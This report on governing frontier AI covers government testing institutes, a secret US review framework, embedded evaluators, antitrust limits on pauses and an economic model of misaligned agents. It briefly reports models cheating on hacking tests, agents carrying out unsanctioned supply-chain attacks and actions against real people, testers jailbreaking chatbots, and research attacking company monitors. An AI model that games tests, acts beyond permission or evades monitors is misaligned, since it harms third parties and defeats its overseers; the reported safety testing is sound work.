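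A government can restrain its own companies without waiting for a treaty. AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, concedes in *How to pace the US frontier* that domestic regulation may be a good place to start. The United States could cap research computing or impose Amodei's waiting period by law, though only for a limited time if China kept going.

### Who could lift each limit

| Measure | Could a company end it alone? | How a company could weaken it |
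|---|---|---|
| Its own delay, shelved release or waiting period | Yes | It can simply resume |
| Reporting threshold | No | Keep training runs below the line |
| Export controls on chips | No | Foreign companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad |
| Legal cap on single training runs | No | Improve algorithms and spend more on other research |
| Legal cap on computing for research | No | Mislabel the work, unless auditors notice |
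| International halt with inspections | No | Hide small sites, or lobby its government to withdraw |

Governments can impose every measure except those in the top row without a company's consent, but most of these measures depend on information that only the company has, such as what each chip is doing. Controls on the supply of new chips need the least cooperation, because chipmakers keep their own sales records, which an AI company cannot alter. But limiting American companies' chip purchases would also slow customer service, medical research and everything else that runs on the same hardware. The US government has so far aimed its chip controls abroad.

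## Can government institutes judge models independently of the companies?

Nearly every outside limit on frontier companies requires outside experts who understand the models. A regulator without them has to accept the company's own account of what a model can do. Critics of the misalignment framing expect this dependence to leave the remedy with the companies. Since 2023, several governments have hired their own experts to test frontier models.

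### Britain's AI Security Institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that the pace of progress surprised even them. That November he announced the AI Safety Institute. The Labour government that followed renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its main subjects are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. These are close to the dangers in the companies' own safety frameworks, most of which also leave out discrimination.

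The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to government supercomputers. Many of its staff turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. The institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year.

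By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* summarizes the institute's first trends report, which found that safeguards were getting better but that testers could still get around them in every system. The following spring, one of the institute's teams broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The institute also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a company network much faster than a skilled hacker, who would need about 20 hours.

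Some of the AI Security Institute's findings concern misalignment. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. In these attacks, an attacker tampers with software that other people install. The institute was willing to embarrass a company whose cooperation it needs, which is good evidence of independence. But it published the result on September 28, after OpenAI had released the model.

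Government testers can also cause harm. During a routine test of hacking ability in 2026, agents the institute was running took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its test systems and published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack.

### The American center and its counterparts

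The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Its head of safety was Paul Christiano, whose definition of alignment Dai criticized. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", ExecutiveGov reported.

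The center still tests models for risks to national security and helps companies write voluntary standards. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The federal body that looks for faults in American models must therefore also resist some foreign rules on those models.

CAISI was to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of the British institute's annual budget. Money matters because agents solve harder tasks when testers pay for more computing power. The British institute warned in July that developers and governments that rely on low-budget tests may underestimate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

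Much of what CAISI has published since the renaming is about Chinese models. It reported security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and evaluated a newer one, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026. In July 2026, CAISI and the British institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, and an international network of them met in Seoul in July to discuss how to test models. Few have any legal power over companies. Australia's proposed law would give its institute some by requiring frontier companies to allow independent evaluation. The European Commission can already evaluate a model and order its withdrawal.

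### How a test before release works

Testing before release usually starts when a company agrees to it and gives the testers access to a nearly finished model. In 2025, for example, the British institute examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment.

Testers learn what a model can do by giving it tasks such as breaking into a simulated network. They check whether its safeguards hold by asking for dangerous information in different ways, then having a program send thousands of variations. Times reporters watched four of the institute's experts do this until a chatbot gave them a recipe for anthrax. The testers report such weaknesses to the company, which tries to fix them and tells the testers what it has done.

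| Question | British institute | American framework of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants access? | The company | The company, if the National Security Agency (NSA) decides that the framework covers the model |
| To which version? | One close to release, without information on how the company trained it | One as close to release as possible |
| For how long? | As long as the company agrees | Up to 30 days before other chosen partners get the model |
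| Who sees the results? | The company, some government agencies and, in part, the public | Officials, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Who can act on them? | The company | Formally the company, though the government has used other powers to restrict a model |

The institute can publish quickly. It was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments in April 2026. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. But it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, and nobody in Britain can stop a release because of a bad test result.

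### The American order and its secret terms

Mythos also prompted the American system. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, requires officials to build classified tests of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, and they work with officials to choose which "trusted partners" get it early. The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing. The Next Web reports that officials had earlier considered a mandatory 90-day review.

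The classified tests that trigger the official review measure only hacking ability, so a model that deceived its users but was bad at hacking could go unreviewed.

The government soon used other powers. Ten days after the order, its export controls on Anthropic took Fable and Mythos offline for all users, and later that month it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Altman had planned a general launch and called the change "bad news". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the result as "de facto involuntary licensing". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing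 scheme without a statute. A company that wants the government's goodwill may comply anyway.

The White House finished the framework around August 1. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the final version with selected companies on August 4 but did not publish it. People who knew about those meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither clearly. During the review, the models must stay in high-security systems that record who uses them. Some federal officials had worried that foreign spies would target models held by the government, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

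The framework exempts open models, although their developers cannot recall them after release. It may also help the largest companies, because they influenced the terms of their own review, and companies that officials did not invite cannot read those terms.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on September 1 to obtain the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participants. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group wants frontier models tested but doesn't trust this administration to do it fairly in secret. More than two dozen organizations, including Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute, also asked the White House to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

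On October 30 the government told Protect Democracy that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list. Twenty-eight of the records are messages telling AI companies which partners could use a covered model before its release. The earliest is from June 25, the day before OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, so officials were already approving early users five weeks before the seven-page framework was finished.

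The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". A foreign intelligence service that knew what the testers check would also know what they miss. That is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, which the order classifies separately, but a weaker one to hide which companies must take part, who decides, and how a company can object. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. If that happened under the present rules, the public might never find out.

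The administration has also obtained promises from companies. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment to internal controls and independent audits after a meeting with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes this as self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to write their own minimum standards for oversight by January 31, 2027, and to hire an outside auditor, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's account of a White House statement.

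### Alignment research outside the companies

The British institute also does alignment research, which weakens the critics' claim that only companies can do it. It has tested whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research and studied how the phrasing of a question affects how much a chatbot flatters users. One of its teams attacks the monitors that frontier companies use on their own agents, which provides an outside check on a common in-house fix.

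Its grant program, the Alignment Project, started with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects. Although Anthropic was among the original backers, the program shows that a government can treat AI risk as misalignment and still pay people outside the frontier companies to work on it.

The companies still control whether anyone uses the results, because even if an outside researcher discovers a better training method, only the developer can apply it to a closed frontier model. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, says of the companies that "they actually strengthen their system with us". Critics could reasonably call this work free quality control for private products.

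The research also has uses that don't depend on the companies. In October the institute published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. It plans to develop these with the industry, so they won't be wholly independent, but a court could consult them when deciding whether a developer took reasonable care, and a legislature could consult them when setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Public research also weakens one of Anthropic's arguments against early lawsuits under SB 1047, which was that nobody yet knew the best practices.

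### Evaluators inside the companies

Some private evaluators now have closer access than the government institutes do. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR employees to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

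OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. OpenAI has more evaluators, but METR's terms at Anthropic look stronger, because a delay can make a warning useless. Evaluators can refuse OpenAI's requests for delay, but those who hope to keep working with the company may find it hard to do so.

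The comparison with bank examiners makes METR's role at Anthropic look more independent than it is. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot remove them if it dislikes their findings, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

In the Medicare case, an evaluator who could see OpenAI's security records in August might have pressed the company to warn Services Australia sooner. But if OpenAI had treated the details as confidential, the evaluator might not have been free to warn the agency directly.

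California has begun to give outside assessors a legal status that companies do not control. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two bills in 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028, to assess the risks of new frontier models. An earlier version also offered certified developers a legal defense. AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on the register from selling or conducting the audits the bill covers.

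These laws let the state, not the developer, decide who is qualified. Neither requires developers to build a way to shut down their models, as SB 1047 would have. Both laws might also have little effect if a federal law overrides state rules on outside auditing, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would.

### Who can turn the testers away

The institutes' greatest weakness is that companies can refuse to cooperate. The British institute can ask companies for more information but cannot require it. It does not learn how the top models are trained, so its testers cannot see whether a developer rewarded the behavior they find.

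Companies have reasons to cooperate even without a legal duty, because they get free expert testing and would look bad if they refused when a competitor agreed. These reasons are weakest when a company expects an embarrassing result. After Trump signed the June order, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called on Congress to make the protections mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Some of the licensing plans would add a veto over releases, but mandatory access does not require one.

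People also move between the institutes and the companies. The British institute recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Someone who hopes for a job at a company may hesitate to criticize it. But a government that hired nobody with frontier company experience would struggle to understand the models.

Rules on financial interests can address part of the problem. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic's value has since risen from about $4 billion to hundreds of billions, and Hogarth called the sale "expensive". Barring staff who leave from joining a tested company for a year or two would address another part, but it would make recruitment even harder.

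Politicians can also change what an institute does. In April 2026 Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, lost his job as head of CAISI four days after he started. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The Defense Department had been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

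In May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The Commerce Department later removed the details from its website without explanation. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research where possible, arguing that the findings help American researchers and businesses and that the NSA and CAISI could work together (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

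Reports published since then include the joint one on Kimi K3 and another on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In late 2024 the British and American institutes had published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Americans who want a government's public assessment of an American model must now rely largely on the British institute.

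## Do these remedies reach competition and ownership?

Disclosure laws, licenses, lawsuits and limits on chips restrict what a company does with its models. They mostly do not address who owns the company, how many rivals it has or how much it owes its suppliers. Critics of the misalignment framing complain that safety advocates neglect these matters too, and the advocates answer this complaint least well.

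Good technical work does not remove competitive pressure. If a company's alignment team finds a serious fault a week before launch and needs two months to fix it, the company may launch anyway because a competitor is about to release a similar model. Similarly, Uber's car hit a pedestrian it had detected in time to brake.

Computing bills add to the pressure. Anthropic has taken on $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami's *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (2026). The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). That is about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, so a long halt would leave the company paying for chips it had less use for. Amazon and Google also have mixed interests, because they rent computing power to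 Anthropic, own shares in it and sell competing models.

Investors may push in the same direction. In Mowshowitz's reading of its listing documents, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI, and that it will not slow down alone. A month later it did delay a training run alone, but only by six weeks. He also notes that it had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford to wait. Fear of falling behind probably matters more than any shortage of money.

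*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) rejects some economists' view that the market will shrink to one company whatever anyone does. As the paper explains their reasoning, training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, as with building a railroad and running one more train. More users also supply more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. If the economists were right, breaking up the leader would achieve little, and governments would do better to regulate it like a utility.

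### Remedies that change the market

The most familiar remedy is antitrust enforcement. Tennessee attorney general Skrmetti and legal scholar Frazier warn that American regulators are too passive about acquisitions in AI. They fear a repeat of social media, where a few giants bought young companies that might have challenged them. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) prefer competition rules that apply in advance, because they expect lawsuits after the fact to be less effective. Such a rule might require a cloud company to offer every developer the same terms as its own AI division.

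A stricter rule would stop cloud companies from owning developers. In November 2024 the Justice Department asked a judge to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, as part of a case about its search monopoly. Anthropic objected that losing Google's investment would help OpenAI and Microsoft, and the department dropped the demand the following March. Such a rule might once have slowed the race by depriving developers of money, but they now have other sources. In November 2026 Anthropic raised about $91.6 billion before fees by selling shares to the public, according to its pricing and closing notices.

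Public computing would let academics and small firms do more work without a cloud company's help. SB 1047 proposed a state cluster, CalCompute, and SB 53 kept a plan to design one. A public laboratory would go further by building models itself. A government could also nationalize a company, which Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have officials study. Public ownership removes shareholder pressure, but a government racing China might be in just as much of a hurry.

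AI executives have suggested taxes and public stakes. Altman proposed in 2021 that large companies pay 2.5 percent of their market value into a national fund each year, in shares. In 2025 Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on the revenue from using AI models. Either measure would spread the gains from AI without making a model safer. A voting stake could change a company's conduct, but the government would then profit from a company it was supposed to restrain.

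| Remedy | Likely effect on the race | Position of safety advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking mergers | Keeps more competitors in it | Mostly leave it alone |
| Separating developers from cloud owners | Slows it only if other investors don't replace the money | Mostly leave it alone |
| Public computing | Helps outside researchers, but could add competitors | Some support; a safety group co-sponsored SB 1047 |
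| Public or nonprofit laboratories | Reduces pressure from investors, though not from other countries | Some support, such as Bengio's LawZero |
| Taxes or public stakes | Little, unless a tax falls on computing power | Seldom among their main demands |

None of the Future of Life Institute's seven recommendations in 2023 dealt with ownership or competition, and neither does MIRI's proposed moratorium or ControlAI's proposed ban, though the institute's 2026 declaration warns about concentrated power. Advocates have some reason to neglect these issues, because a moratorium would apply equally to a monopoly and a startup. But if governments never impose one, the market will continue to determine how fast companies develop AI.

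### Why rivals may not agree to stop

Competition policy can conflict with a halt to AI development. If a regulator broke up the leading companies, an agreement to stop could become harder to reach, because five companies form ten pairs that have to trust each other, while twenty form 190. The new companies would also have to catch up. Leaving the market concentrated carries a different risk, since a few executives who can agree to stop can also agree on prices.

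An agreement among AI companies to pause development could violate American antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms. But when competitors plainly agree to limit output, courts condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it, and a joint pause would limit the output of AI models. Even if a court did consider the reasons, safety might not excuse the pause. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's defense that competitive bidding endangered the public. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage.

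The risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities and notifies its competitors. The competitors then pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger.

| Form of pause | What holds companies to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Public pressure | Low |
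| Each company hires the same auditor, who runs tests and triggers pauses | Separate contracts with the auditor | Moderate |
| Companies sign a formal agreement | Mutual commitments and inspections | High |
| A law orders them all to stop | Legal penalties | Largely disappears |

Notices, inspections and penalties would make companies keep to a pause, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an unlawful agreement existed. Felstead wants regulators to explain when a pause might be lawful, though he opposes a general exemption for AI companies. In an earlier article for Lawfare he suggested copying the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

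In September, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin, the Associated Press reported. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators had already tried to add an exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Hawley, who wants compulsory testing, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

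Antitrust experts are less hostile to cooperation than the politicians are. Most respondents to a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance, such as the Justice Department telling companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. One respondent warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. The Chamber published selected answers rather than a count, so they are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

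The law thus favors limits imposed on companies from outside over limits they agree on privately. This gives companies that want a joint halt a legal reason to ask for a statute. Critics who distrust those companies have reason to oppose an exemption, even if the halt would be wise.

### Would the market restrain misaligned agents?

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether prices could discipline misaligned AI without any agreement. He imagines many small firms that each give an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses some of it for useful work and diverts the rest to an unauthorized task, such as gaming a test. The owner knows what the agent values but cannot control how it divides the capacity.

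The agent tries to maximize *m* × profit + *f(b)*, where *m* is the fraction of profit the owner can expect to keep, *b* is the capacity the agent diverts, and *f(b)* is its reward for diverting it. Each extra unit of diversion adds less reward than the one before. Diversion also endangers everyone, as when an agent attacks another company. If agents divert a total of *X*, the probability of a disaster that destroys a fixed share of output is 1 − e^(−ξ*X*), where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is.

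When agents divert more AI away from useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives an agent that cares about profit a reason to return to useful work. But a likely disaster reduces expected profit without changing the reward for gaming the test, so useful work becomes less attractive.

The outcome can depend on what the agents expect. In Pinter's example, where a disaster destroys 99 percent of output, the same economy has three possible outcomes. The last two columns below follow from his formulas.

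| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Expected consumption, compared with no diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 14% | about 86% |
| 35% | about 83% | about 17% |
| 87% | about 99% | about 1.5% |

The middle outcome is unstable, since a small error in expectations would push the economy toward one of the others.

Pinter then lets owners choose how much capacity to install. With a single industry, they can install too much, because each ignores how their expansion raises wages and adds to a shared risk. Under his conditions, a small coordinated cut would leave people better off. With two industries, the market can invest too little in one. In his example, expanding AI in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, so software agents do more useful work and total diversion falls. A charge on capacity therefore helps in one industry but does harm in the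 other. The benefit of expansion disappears if customers can easily substitute one product for the other.

More checking by owners does not always help either. If every firm verifies its agents' work, wages rise, which partly undoes the improvement. A coordinated shift of some money from capacity to verification can still make people better off. Pinter starts from misalignment and arrives at taxes and collective limits, not the technical fixes inside AI companies that critics of the framing expect.

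To estimate the size of these effects, Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameters. Their central values produced a single outcome with little diversion and little added risk, although worse scenarios led to much larger losses. This is weak evidence that the market is safe, because the values are guesses. Nobody has measured how an agent weighs a test score against its owner's profit, or how much diversion raises the chance of a disaster. Agreement among the models would add little evidence, because they were trained on much the same text. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory. His firms are also too small to affect prices, and they use AI rather than race to build it, so we can learn little from his results about rivalry among five frontier companies.

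### Anthropic's own answer

The owners Pinter describes care about their own income, but Anthropic's founders have tried to design a company whose owners cannot simply demand profit. The company is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its stock market registration, describes five classes of share.

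| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
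| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires | Yes |

The structure protects the company fairly well from investor pressure. Public shareholders cannot replace the board to get faster growth, the partners' N shares carry no vote, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, but they would not lose control by doing so. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most founders cannot agree, their share of the vote is cast in the same proportions as the public's. That share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

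Anthropic's trust does much less about the race or the leases, and it answers to few outsiders. The trustees choose their own successors, and their agreement with the company is not public (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). They have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together could overrule them, and that they look more like a good corporate board than a body of AI safety experts. The four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, and a Harvard physicist.

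OpenAI's history shows that a legal right to control a company can fail in practice. Its nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that a safety committee of the nonprofit be able to halt a release. OpenAI's own directors sit on that committee, but the company made the commitment to two states and cannot quietly abandon it.

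Anthropic's public purpose has weaker protection. Delaware law lets shareholders sue if directors neglect it, but in a listed company of Anthropic's size they must hold at least $2 million of stock. People harmed by an unsafe model have no such right unless they also own enough stock.
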